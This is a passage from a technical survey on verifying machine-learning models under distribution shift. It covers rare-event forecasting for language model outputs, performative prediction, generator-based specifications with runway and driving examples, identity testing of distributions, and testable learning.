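Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often estimates the probability of the rarest outputs as zero because it never finds a prompt that triggers them. They propose reaching the rare event through a series of more common ones. For example, nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten give a probability of 10⁻⁹. Their method was often the most accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates equally. When they penalised underestimates more heavily,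 the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that a safety auditor might prefer.

This work still concerns small models, single tokens and a distribution that somebody has written down. Wu and Hilton's eight distributions also draw the tokens independently. Real sentences are so improbable under such distributions that c would be astronomically large, making the limit on failures in deployment useless.

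In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with full-sized models and more natural prompts. A language model may respond differently each time it receives the same prompt, so every prompt has an elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. If a model receives a million prompts that each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure.

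Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability in a large set of prompts from a much smaller test set. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, and under this assumption it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the forecast is about 0.2% for 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for 100,000. In practice, the researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set.

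They tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the prompt-set sizes they tried, forecasts of the riskiest prompt's risk were too low 34% of the time.

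These forecasts assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because another language model wrote all the requests for a given substance from the same instruction, and the researchers divided them at random into test and deployment sets. The results therefore show that the method can extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a larger one, but they don't show that it can extrapolate from artificial prompts to real ones. Jones and colleagues hope that past prompts represent future ones for many risks, and suggest collecting them from earlier use or a small trial. They add that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model and that users may put it to new uses as it becomes more capable.

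### When prompts depend on the model

Such adaptation makes the deployment distribution depend partly on M. *Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced a general theory of this effect. In its example, a bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default charges a high interest rate, which can itself make default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also called *Performative Prediction*, note that machine learning has traditionally neglected such feedback, which then appears as distribution shift.

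The theory replaces the fixed distribution with a distribution map, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines as a function from a model's parameters θ to the distribution D(θ) that emerges once people use the model. A bound on M's errors in use should therefore apply under D(θ), where θ are M's parameters. Prompts collected from users of an earlier model come from a different distribution.

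Suppose the developers of the medical assistant reduce its failure rate on questions with misspelled names from 30% to 15%, while its failure rate on other questions stays at 1%. If 2% of questions still contained a misspelling, the overall failure rate would fall from 1.58% to 1.28%. But patients notice the improvement and stop checking their spelling, so the share of questions with a misspelling rises to 20%. The overall failure rate is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 15% = 3.8%. The new model therefore fails more than twice as often in use as the old one did, even though it is better on misspelled questions and just as good on the rest.

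Separate bounds for the two sorts of question would still hold after this change, because only the proportions of the two have shifted. But they would not cover a new sort of question that an attacker invents after studying M's refusals. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) argues that such attacks can be seen as performative prediction, because the attacker changes the input in response to the model.

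A specification can include a rule for how users react. One Lumos program chooses each next question in a conversation according to whether M complied, so each model faces its own distribution of prompts. The certificate covers attackers who follow that rule. If M refuses, the rule moves to a question further from the harmful goal, but a real attacker might rephrase the original request or return the next day with a method from an internet forum.

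## Specifications learned from data by generative models

Ranges, population models and prompt programs can only include changes that somebody knows how to describe. Darkening a picture took one multiplication, but no rule that simple adds snow. Snow covers kerbs and road markings, piles up on top of a sign but rarely on its face, and turns to grey slush where cars have driven, so its effect on a pixel depends on what that pixel shows. A new camera is also hard to describe, because it can alter colour, sharpness and noise at once.

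Developers can instead photograph the same streets with and without snow and train a generative model, which learns from examples to produce new data resembling them. The generator g takes a picture x and a short list of numbers z, the latent variable, and returns a changed picture g(z, x). Usually nobody assigns a meaning to these numbers. During training they come to encode whatever distinguishes one changed version from another, such as the depth of the snow. The specification is the set of all pictures that g produces from latent values of norm at most δ:

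S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ}.

The handwritten set of darkened pictures had the same form, but there a person wrote g. If y is the right answer for x, the property to prove is

M(g(z, x)) = y for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ.

Since x is fixed, g and M together form one network whose only input is z, and a verifier can check it like any other. If z has 20 numbers, the verifier handles 20 inputs instead of the road classifier's 12,288, although the joined network has more layers. Many generators end in an S-shaped function, which is an obstacle because most verifiers are designed for functions made of straight pieces. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) developed a refinement method for such generators in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*.

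### Learning changes from pairs of pictures

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn S(x) from pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is a changed version of x. They use a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks:

- The encoder receives both pictures and outputs a normal distribution over latent values that could turn x into x̃.
- The prior network receives only x and outputs a normal distribution over latent values for changes in general.
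- The decoder is the generator g.

Training makes the decoder reproduce x̃ accurately while keeping the encoder's distribution close to the prior network's, as measured by the KL divergence. The finished specification uses a ball around the prior network's mean, with distances measured in that network's standard deviations, and doesn't need the encoder.

Wong and Kolter want S(x) to contain a close approximation of x̃, and prove a theorem about when it does. Suppose that, for a given pair, the decoder's squared error averages at most e over the encoder's latent values, and that the KL divergence for the i-th latent number is at most Kᵢ/2. Let r be the radius of a ball that holds a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution with as many dimensions as z. Then some picture in S(x) has a squared distance of at most e/(1 − α) from x̃, provided that

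δ ≥ B · r + √(ΣKᵢ),

where B depends on the Kᵢ and is at least 1.

The bound on the distance follows from an averaging argument. If every latent value in the ball around the encoder's mean gave an error above e/(1 − α), those values alone would raise the average error above e, so at least one of them must give an error of at most e/(1 − α). The condition on δ ensures that this value also lies in the ball around the prior network's mean. A second theorem bounds the average error of random draws from S(x), but that bound grows exponentially with r and the Kᵢ.

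In the theorem's ideal limit, e and all the Kᵢ fall to zero. The encoder's distribution then equals the prior network's, so z carries no information about x̃, yet the decoder must reproduce x̃ perfectly. This is possible only if each picture has a single changed version. In practice the Kᵢ stay well above zero. For changes in lighting, Wong and Kolter used 256 latent numbers and measured an average KL divergence of 65.8. With α = ½, r is about 16 and √(ΣKᵢ) about 11.5, so for a pair with that divergence the theorem requires δ to be at least 27.5. They used 17, the largest distance between the two networks' means on any pair in a held-out validation set, so the case for their learned set rests on measurements.

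They made these on test pairs, using the mean squared difference between x̃ and pictures in S(x).

| Changes | δ | Closest picture found | Random picture | Most distant picture found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 corruptions of small photographs, including snow and fog | 28 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
| 25 lighting conditions in about 1,000 scenes | 17 | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.13 |

Image-processing software made the snow and fog, so only the lighting data test the method on changes that a camera recorded.

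The radius δ is hard to interpret. In the corruption experiment, a ball of radius 5 contains all the motion blur but leaves out snow, frost and fog. Wu and colleagues point out that the scaling makes the same δ mean different things for different pictures and generators. A certificate "up to δ = 5" is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which changes fall inside the ball.

Wong and Kolter also certified classifiers on the learned sets, using a method in which the classifier takes a majority vote over random latent values. At radius 3.9, which covers half of the encoded corruptions, their best result was certifying 39.4% of test pictures. At radius 10.2, which covers three quarters, they could certify none. They also tested classifiers by searching directly for mistakes, which does not prove that none exist. At radius 10.2, a classifier trained on the worst pictures in S(x)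 remained correct on 55.6% of test pictures in this search, compared with 17.8% for one trained on the corrupted pictures themselves.

### Proving that an aircraft stays on the runway

A generator can also draw a picture from scratch. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a controller that steers a taxiing Cessna using a camera on its wing. A network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. To specify which pictures look like a runway, the researchers trained a generator on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. The generator takes p, θ and two latent numbers, which represent differences such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Joining the generator to the controller gives a network with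 four inputs.

The proof has four steps:

1. Divide all combinations of p and θ into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering angles that the joined network can produce, whatever the latent values.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could enter next.
4. Follow these links to find out which cells could lead off the runway, and where the aircraft can be after each step.

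Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position across its width if the heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards. They also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, with a heading error below 10 degrees, reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

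These results hold for the pictures that the generator can produce. All its training pictures show one 200-metre stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, say the proof was feasible because it used grey pictures of 8 by 16 pixels instead of colour ones of 200 by 360, and replaced the original generator with a small network trained to imitate it.

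Katz and colleagues changed the specification again after seeing their first verification results. The latent numbers originally ran from −1 to 1, but values near the edges often produced pictures with visible defects, so the researchers narrowed the range to −0.8 to 0.8, removing 36% of the possible latent pairs. They report that the generator still matched the training pictures about as well as before. Without such a check, narrowing the range could remove real runway scenes along with the defects.

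### Latent numbers that stand for physical conditions

Nobody can say what weather or light a latent value of 0.8 represents in that generator. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) instead train a generator whose latent values are physical quantities, such as lighting. A driving simulator records these quantities with each picture, so a range for each latent value describes a range of conditions, much as an operational design domain does.

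Akinwande and colleagues' main test is whether a car brakes before it reaches an obstacle. On held-out colour pictures, their new generator scored 0.823 for structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier generator with 130 times as many parameters scored 0.489. The team divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and spent 550 hours of graphics-processor time. They proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498. Of the other 1,825, they had not yet analysed 1,822.

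Most of those failures have little to do with the camera. Full braking slows the simulated car at 7.93 m/s², so from 30 m/s it needs about 57 metres to stop. Repeating this calculation for every speed up to 30 m/s and distance up to 60 metres shows that no controller could stop in time from about 31% of the starting states.

The specification also lets the latent numbers change freely at every step, 20 times a second, so it includes drives on which the light jumps from bright to dim and back within a tenth of a second. This over-approximation can cause spurious failures.

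Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces, and that they trained and tested it only on simulated pictures. The similarity score is an average, so it does not give the share of real camera pictures that the generator can reproduce, which someone relying on the proof would need to know.

### Neural networks as terms in a formula

A learned network can also recognise the situations in which a requirement applies. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, consider the rule that a self-driving car must slow down when a stop sign comes into view. Stop signs are as hard to define in pixels as pedestrians are, so Xie and colleagues train a second network g to detect them and write the rule for the driving network f as

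if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

The network g is called a specification network. The language NESAL allows logical formulas over the inputs and outputs of several such networks. A formula has a condition on the inputs, a list of networks to run on them, and a condition that the results must satisfy. The verifier translates the conditions and the networks into constraints that existing tools can solve. Another specification network could restrict the claim to realistic pictures.

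If g fails to recognize snow-covered stop signs, the rule doesn't require f to brake for them, so f can pass verification even if it drives past them. If g misclassifies a red balloon as a stop sign, the rule requires f to brake for the balloon. The verifier also searches every possible picture, including television static, and may find some static that g classifies as a stop sign. A network that filters out unrealistic pictures would help, but it can make the same kinds of mistakes.

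Xie and colleagues consider it crucial to train g on different data from f, and they would prefer that it also have a different design. They suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply specification networks, much as a public agency could supply a population model.

### Missing cases and unreal outputs

Let R(x) be the set of real changed versions of x, such as every photograph that the car's camera could take of the same street in snow. A proof that M is right on all of S(x) covers R(x) only if S(x) contains R(x). If S(x) leaves out a real picture, called a missing case, M may fail on that picture despite the proof. S(x) may also include pictures outside R(x), called unreal outputs, which can cause false alarms.

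People are much more likely to notice false alarms than missing cases. As Wu and colleagues explain, a failed proof comes with a counterexample, which developers can inspect to see whether M or the generator is at fault. A successful proof provides no such example to inspect. Wong and Kolter therefore prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small. But enlarging the set by increasing δ won't necessarily bring in the missing cases. If the generator's training data contained no snow at night, for example, a larger δ may only add stranger images of snow in daytime.

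Developers can measure missing cases on held-out pairs by searching S(x) for the picture closest to x̃. The search may overlook a closer one, so the true distance can only be smaller than the one reported. Even a small distance leaves a gap, because M could be right on the generated picture and wrong on the real one beside it. To close it, a verifier can also allow every change of size at most a to each generated picture. (Katz and colleagues list combining generated variation with such noise as future work.) If x and x̃ have the same right answer,

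Pr[M is wrong on x̃] ≤ Pr[the proof fails for x] + Pr[x̃ is further than a from S(x)].

Suppose the proof succeeds for 95% of street pictures. The developers draw 299 new pairs at random, and every x̃ lies within a of S(x). By the same calculation as for the 299 daytime pictures, they can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such pairs lie further away, and therefore that M's error rate on the snowy pictures is below 6%.

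The developers could also have tested M directly on those 299 snowy pictures, and 299 right answers would have given a bound of 1% without a generator. The learned set is useful when the mix of changes shifts. If next winter brings more heavy snow, the direct bound no longer applies, but the proof still covers heavy snow that lies within a of S(x).

Unrealistic outputs are harder to measure. Wong and Kolter search for the picture in S(x) farthest from x̃, but a large distance doesn't show that the picture is unrealistic. If x̃ shows a dusting of snow, a realistic picture of the same street after a blizzard will also be far from x̃. More photographs of each street would help, since developers could compare a generated picture with the nearest photograph, but somebody would still have to look at the generated pictures and judge whether they are realistic.

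Training doesn't rule out unreal outputs either, because it controls the average error, while a verifier searches for the worst case. Wong and Kolter give the example of an error that is zero except for a spike of height h and width 2/h². As h grows, the average error shrinks towards zero while the largest error grows without limit. A verifier could find the spike even though random samples would almost never land on it.

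### Gaps inherited from the training data

Suppose the developers of the road classifier photograph 5,000 streets with and without snow, always by day. They train both M and the generator on some of these pictures and keep the other pairs to check the specification. The generator learns daytime snow, and S(x) covers the daytime snow in the held-out pairs very well. Snow lit by headlights is absent from M's training data, from the specification and from the test of the specification. Katz and colleagues used an even weaker measure, because they compared the generator's pictures with the ones it had trained on.

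Sato, Kuruma and Ogawa (2020), in *Unsupposable Test-data Generation for Machine-learned Software*, tried to generate "unsupposable" data, meaning realistic cases that developers would not have thought of. They used a variational autoencoder, which normally produces data similar to its training set, so they chose latent values that would rarely come up. In one experiment they generated 100 unusual records from data on house sales, then judged by hand whether each was realistic and unlike the existing ones. They also set the rarity of the latent values by trial and error. The method can produce odd combinations of known features, but someone who knows about houses has to decide which combinations could exist.

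Pairs from another source would test the snow generator better. Fixed traffic cameras photograph the same streets in every season, day and night. If their snowy daytime pictures lie close to S(x) but their snowy night pictures lie far from it, the developers have found a gap in the specification that their own held-out pairs could not show.

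## Testing a specification against samples

Wing's first remedy for the circularity is to validate D by means other than those used to build M. Comparing the snow generator with pictures from fixed traffic cameras is an example. *Trustworthy AI* lists several statistical tools that could help, including predictive checking, residual analysis and sensitivity analysis, but does not develop any of them.

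A specification that is a set of inputs is simple to check, because the calculation for the 299 daytime pictures also bounds the share of inputs from actual use that lie outside the set. A distribution takes more work to check, because it can cover every input that comes up in use and still get their frequencies wrong.

### Predictive checks

A predictive check compares fresh data with data simulated from D:

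1. Choose a statistic, which is a number that anyone can compute from a sample, such as an average or a share.
2. Collect data that played no part in writing D, and compute the statistic on them.
3. Simulate many samples of the same size from D, and compute the statistic on each.
4. See whether the fresh value would be ordinary among the simulated ones.

In the FairSquare work's model of job applicants, minority applicants attended colleges ranked five places lower on average. Suppose a firm collects 1,000 new applications, 159 of them from minority applicants, and computes the difference in average college rank between the groups. In 95% of samples of this make-up simulated from the model, the difference is between 3.3 and 6.7 places. If the difference in the firm's sample is 0.5 places, the model is wrong and no longer supports the verdict that the hiring program is unfair.

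Whether a specification passes depends heavily on which statistic the firm checks. FairSquare's Bayesian networks use the mean and standard deviation of women's capital gains from the income data, so new records from the same source would probably match both. But simulated samples of 1,000 women usually contain between 423 and 485 with a negative gain, and the real records contain none. A firm would therefore reject the model if it counted negative gains, but not if it checked only averages.

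Somebody has to think of the right statistic, and people who forgot something when they wrote D may well forget it again when they check D.

### Comparing two distributions in every respect

Identity testing tries to remove that choice. Let R be the unknown distribution that the fresh data come from. An identity test receives D and a sample from R, and either accepts or rejects D. It has to meet two conditions, for a chosen distance ε and a chosen risk δ:

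- Completeness: if R = D, the test accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Soundness: if the total variation distance between D and R is more than ε, the test rejects with probability at least 1 − δ.

Total variation distance is the most that any event's probability can differ between D and R. If the test accepts D, developers can therefore add ε to any failure probability they calculated under D and use the result as an upper bound under R, unless the sample happened to be misleading.

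Neither condition applies if R differs from D by less than ε. This gap matters because a handwritten distribution is never exactly right. For example, real applicants' work experience doesn't follow a perfect normal curve. A test may therefore reject D over a flaw too small to affect any decision. After a rejection, developers have reason to look for the difference, but they still have to find out whether it matters.

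The number of samples is a much bigger problem. Suppose each input consists of n yes-or-no features and D makes all 2ⁿ combinations equally likely. An identity test then needs a number of samples proportional to 2^(n/2)/ε², a known result that Rubinfeld and Vasilyan cite in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (2022). For n = 100, 2^(n/2) alone is about 10¹⁵. A lender with 100 such features for each applicant would need over 100,000 times as many applicants as there are people in the world.

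The birthday problem explains why. Suppose someone secretly picks half of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations at random, and R draws uniformly from that half. R gives this half a probability of 1 and D gives it ½, so the distance between R and D is ½, which is large. But the tester doesn't know which half was picked, and until a combination repeats, every draw is new to the tester, just as it would be under D. Repeats are more frequent under R, but under either distribution they only become likely after about 2⁵⁰ draws. For features that vary continuously, exact repeats may never occur, and no finite sample is enough.

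### Agreement on a limited class of questions

An event that consists of half of all combinations, picked at random, is of no interest to a lender. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, by Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), therefore requires D and R to agree only on a chosen class F of yes-or-no questions about an input. The fooling distance between them is the largest disagreement on any of these questions:

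dist_F(D, R) = sup |Pr_D[f(x) = yes] − Pr_R[f(x) = yes]|, over all f in F.

If F contains every possible question, the fooling distance is the total variation distance. In one of the paper's examples, about patients with a certain disease, the questions are small decision trees, such as "Is the patient over 60 and a smoker?" A large fooling distance then means that some group with a simple description is over-represented among the patients.

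For every question in F, the basic test compares the share of "yes" answers under D with the share in the sample, and rejects D if the two differ by more than ε/2 on any question. The test works as long as every share in the sample is within ε/2 of the true share under R. Then, if R = D, no difference can exceed ε/2. If R and D differ by more than ε on some question, the share in the sample must differ from the share under D by more than ε/2 on that question.

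For a finite list of K questions, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of samples:

m = 2 ln(2K/δ) / ε².

For the lender with 100 yes-or-no features, F could contain every question about the values of up to three of them, such as "Is the applicant over 70, retired and without a mortgage?" There are about 1.3 million such questions. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, about 14,200 applicants are enough to check them all.

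Infinite classes need another measure of size, the VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs for which the questions in F can produce every possible pattern of "yes" and "no". Questions that compare a weighted sum of 99 features with a threshold have d = 100. The number of samples needed is on the order of d/ε², so d = 100 and ε = 0.05 give 40,000, up to a constant factor. Bun and colleagues point out that even the class of all questions a computer can answer within a fixed polynomial number of steps needs only polynomially many samples.

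The argument for soundness uses only the sample, R and F, so it holds whatever D is. Developers whose specification fails can therefore correct it and test it again on the same sample without losing confidence, as long as they fixed F before looking at the data. Predictive checks don't have this protection if people keep inventing new statistics until one gives the result they want.

### A bound that depends on D

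The d/ε² bound holds for every D, so it can be larger than necessary for a particular one. Bun and colleagues obtain a finer result from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well answers to the questions in F can match random coin tosses. To calculate it, one draws m inputs from D, tosses a coin for each, and finds the question whose answers best match the coins. If "yes" goes with heads and "no" with tails on 60% of the inputs, the score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. (A question whose answers are the opposite of the coins on 60% of the inputs scores the same.) The Rademacher complexity for m inputs is the average of the best score over many repetitions. It usually falls as m grows, because a longer run of coin tosses is harder to match.

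Once this average is ε/16 or less, m samples plus a number proportional to ln(1/δ)/ε² are enough for an identity test. If the average for m inputs is still above 4ε, and m is not too small, every identity test needs at least about √m samples. For example, if the questions can still match a million coin tosses that well, every test needs at least about a thousand samples.

The lower bound follows from the same birthday argument. The coins divide the m inputs into two heaps. Some question in F distinguishes the heaps, so at least one heap must differ from D on that question. But draws from that heap look like draws from D until one repeats, which takes about √m draws.

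For some classes, a test needs on the order of √m samples rather than m. For example, if each question asks whether a number lies in one of k intervals, a test needs on the order of √k samples for a fixed ε, while learning such a rule from examples takes on the order of k.

These results count samples and ignore computing time, although a class can contain far more questions than any computer could go through. Bun and colleagues turn the search into a learning problem. They mix fresh inputs, labelled 1, with an equal number simulated from D, labelled 0, and train a classifier from F to tell them apart. The lowest possible error rate is

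½ · (1 − dist_F(D, R)).

A fooling distance of 0.1 means that the best classifier in F is wrong 45% of the time. If the best classifier does no better than chance, D passes. But it is hard to know whether the trained classifier is close to the best in F. When an ordinary training run fails to separate real from simulated inputs, D may be good or the training may have gone badly.

### Which questions matter for M and P

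If P is a bound on M's error rate, it would be enough to ask whether M is wrong about each input, since the bound for total variation distance used no other event. But checking this requires the right answer for each input. Developers who have right answers for the fresh inputs can count M's mistakes directly, as they do for the held-out error bound, and don't need D for that purpose.

Without those answers, developers have to make F broad enough to contain the question about M's mistakes, or something close to it, even though they don't know where M is wrong. Bun and colleagues use "error distinguisher" to mean the question of whether a classifier in F gives the wrong answer. They prove that a test for F can be converted into a test for its error distinguishers if someone can supply the right answer for any input on request. Someone could do this for road pictures, but not for loans, because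 nobody knows whether an imaginary applicant would have repaid.

Fairness can be easier to test, because demographic parity depends on how many applicants belong to the minority and how many in each group M accepts, and we can read both from M's own output. The main difficulty is the precision required. In the hiring model, 15.9% of applicants belong to the minority and 1.43% both belong to it and are successful, so the minority's hiring rate is 9.0%. If both shares may be off by one percentage point, the true rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 16.3%. Cutting the tolerance to a tenth of a point narrows this range to between 8.3% and 9.7%, but by the formula above, testing the three shares that determine both groups' rates then takes nearly ten million applicants. Testing the minority's hiring rate directly to within one point takes about 74,000 minority applicants.

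If the class of questions is too small, bad specifications can pass. Suppose D says that an applicant is over 50 with probability one half and, independently, owns a home with probability one half. In reality, half of applicants are over 50, and they all own homes, while no younger applicant does. Any question about just one feature gets "yes" equally often under D and in reality, so the fooling distance for such questions is zero, although the total variation distance is ½. A program that accepts only younger home owners and older tenants accepts half of all applicants under D but none in reality.

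Adding questions about pairs would expose this error. But even the 1.3 million questions about up to three features can miss a dependence among four. If the number of "yes" answers among the first four features is always even, and everything else is random, each of these questions gets the same share of "yes" as it would from independent coin tosses.

A few questions can be enough if people know the general form of R. Suppose college rank follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and its mean is 25 under D and 30 under R. The answer to "Is the rank below 27.5?" is "yes" for 60% of applicants under D and 40% under R, and that difference equals the total variation distance between D and R. Bun and colleagues use this idea for several families of distributions with a simple structure. But it again relies on an assumption about the form of the data. If the developers wrote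 D as a normal distribution because they believe that all such quantities are normal, the test will rely on the same mistaken belief.

### Algorithms that may refuse

Testing can also form part of the learning algorithm. Many fast algorithms have a guarantee that holds only if the inputs have a particular distribution, for example if each feature is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The guarantee is that M's error rate will be at most ε above that of the best classifier in some class. It holds for any labels, so even the best classifier in that class may have a high error rate.

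Held-out data cannot show whether such an algorithm has succeeded. In an example from Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, ε is 0.01 and M errs on about 25% of fresh data. The algorithm may have failed, missing a nearly perfect classifier because the inputs did not have the assumed distribution. Or it may have succeeded, because the assumption is true and no classifier in the class has an error rate below 24%. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) attributes this problem to nobody knowing the best possible error rate in advance.

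Rubinfeld and Vasilyan therefore proposed pairing each learning algorithm with a tester for its assumption, an approach now known as testable learning. The pair has to satisfy two conditions:

- Soundness: for any distribution of the data, it is unlikely that the tester accepts and M misses the guarantee.
- Completeness: if the inputs have the assumed distribution, the tester probably accepts.

The tester only has to catch departures from normality that would make this algorithm fail. It does not have to establish that the inputs are normal, which no finite sample could do. For linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester computes moments, the averages of products of features. A standard normal variable has an average of 0, an average square of 1 and an average fourth power of 3, and the average product of two independent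 ones is 0. The tester first rejects if extreme values are too common, then compares all moments up to a certain degree with those of independent standard normal variables. If they match closely, a low-degree polynomial can approximate the best linear classifier, and the learning algorithm finds M by fitting such a polynomial.

Some assumptions take far more time to test than to use. For the class of convex regions in n dimensions, an algorithm can learn without testing the assumption in time roughly n^√n for a fixed ε, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any learner and tester together need time exponential in n. They prove the same for monotone rules, in which changing a feature from "no" to "yes" never changes the answer from "yes" to "no".

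### Refusing after a shift

In testable learning, the training data and the later data still come from one distribution. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, dropped that requirement. Their algorithms receive labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled inputs from the distribution on which M will work. An algorithm either refuses or outputs a classifier, again under two conditions:

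- Soundness: with probability at least 1 − δ, if the algorithm outputs a classifier, its error rate on the new distribution is within the guaranteed bound.
- Completeness: if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the algorithm accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

The theorems make no assumption about how the new inputs are distributed. Their assumption about the answers concerns λ, the lowest value of err_train(h) + err_new(h) among all classifiers h in the class. If λ = 0, one classifier in the class is right on both the old and new data, and the bound is ε. Otherwise the bound is ε plus a multiple of λ.

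A small example shows how an algorithm can guarantee answers it has never seen. Suppose two numbers describe each road picture, making it a point on a plane, and the right answer is "pedestrian" on one side of a straight line through the origin. From the training pictures, the algorithm determines the line's direction to within 0.9 degrees. Every line that is still possible gives the same answers as the learned line outside two narrow wedges, which together cover 3.6 of the 360 degrees. If the training points lie evenly around the origin, 1% of them fall in the wedges.

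The algorithm now counts how many of the new, unlabelled points fall there. If 1% do, the learned line errs on at most about 1% of new pictures, even if the other 99% have moved to parts of the map where training points were scarce. If 30% do, the algorithm rejects the shift. Its decision therefore depends on how many new points land where the training data leave the correct label uncertain.

This method fails when the line is far from the origin, because nearly all training points then lie on one side and have the same answer, which gives little information about the line's direction. In that case, Klivans and colleagues use moments to check that few of the new points are that far out either, and let M give the common answer everywhere. The follow-up *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) proves that algorithms that use the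 data only through averages cannot avoid the extra computation that such lopsided data require. Much faster algorithms exist for several linear conditions that must all hold at once, provided that each answer appears in at least a fraction ε of the training examples.

The table compares running times for n features. O and Ω leave out constant factors, and a tilde means logarithmic factors are left out too.

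| Class of classifiers | No shift | Possible shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear classifiers | n^Õ(1/ε²) | n^O(log 1/ε) if λ = 0, otherwise n^Õ(1/ε²) |
| ℓ linear conditions that must all hold | n^Õ(1/ε²) for constant ℓ | n^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | n^O(log(s/ε)) | n^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Convex regions, monotone rules | at least 2^Ω(n) | at least 2^Ω(n) |

These results assume that training inputs follow a standard normal distribution or, for decision trees and monotone rules, have independent and evenly balanced yes-or-no features. Klivans and colleagues also have an algorithm for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. It runs in time polynomial in n and 1/ε and allows λ to be above zero.

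Most of the other running times are far from practical. With ten features and ε = 0.1, n^(1/ε²) is 10¹⁰⁰. The error bound can also be a large multiple of λ. The general method based on moments, which covers decision trees, guarantees an error rate of at most 32λ + ε, so when λ is 3%, the bound is 96% plus ε. Comparing the two distributions by an older measure would lower the bound to 2λ + ε, but every known way of computing that measure takes exponential time, even for linear classifiers.

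Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended the approach to networks that predict a number. If the algorithm accepts, the square root of M's average squared error on the new data is at most

opt + λ + ε,

where opt is the best value of this error on the training data for any network in the class, and λ is again the best combined value for old and new data. For networks with one hidden layer of S-shaped units and inputs of limited size, the running time is polynomial. The training inputs no longer have to be normal, but they must meet a condition on how often extreme values occur.

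The algorithms are still slow for deeper networks. For a broad class of networks with t layers of weights and k units in the first hidden layer, the running time grows as 2 to the power of about k√k · 2^(t−1)/ε. With k = 100, t = 3 and ε = 0.1, this exponent is 40,000, ignoring constants. The algorithms also fit their own model by a special procedure, so a company cannot use them to certify a language model it has already trained.

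Chandrasekaran and colleagues also require a limit on how large the correct values in the new data can be, and they prove that some such limit is necessary. Without one, a few enormous values, too rare to matter otherwise, could make the average squared error arbitrarily large.

### What unlabelled inputs cannot show

The dependence on λ is unavoidable too. Klivans and colleagues prove this with two cases, in which f is the rule behind the training labels:

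- Case 1: the new inputs have the training distribution, and the right answer to x is f(x).
- Case 2: the new inputs have the training distribution, and the right answer to x is the opposite of f(x).

As in Ben-David and colleagues' example of alternating points, the algorithm receives the same data in both cases. A classifier that errs on 1% of the inputs in the first case errs on 99% in the second. Completeness still requires the algorithm to accept, because the inputs have not changed. This does not violate soundness, because λ is 1 in the second case and the bound therefore guarantees nothing. But the developers could learn that λ is 1 only from the new labels.

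Klivans and colleagues call this construction contrived, and such a complete reversal is unlikely on a real road. Smaller changes of the same kind, such as the new rule about people on electric scooters, are common. If 3% of the pictures without other pedestrians show someone on an electric scooter, the error rate of a classifier that follows the old rule may rise from 2% to nearly 5%, while every test on unlabelled pictures gives the same result as before.

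Identity tests have this limitation whenever the sample contains only inputs, no matter how many questions F contains. A modest number of labels removes it. Among 400 fresh pictures labelled under the new rule, the developers would expect about 20 mistakes instead of 8. They could also treat each picture and its answer as a single input and test whether D gets the combination right.

### Which part of the circle remains

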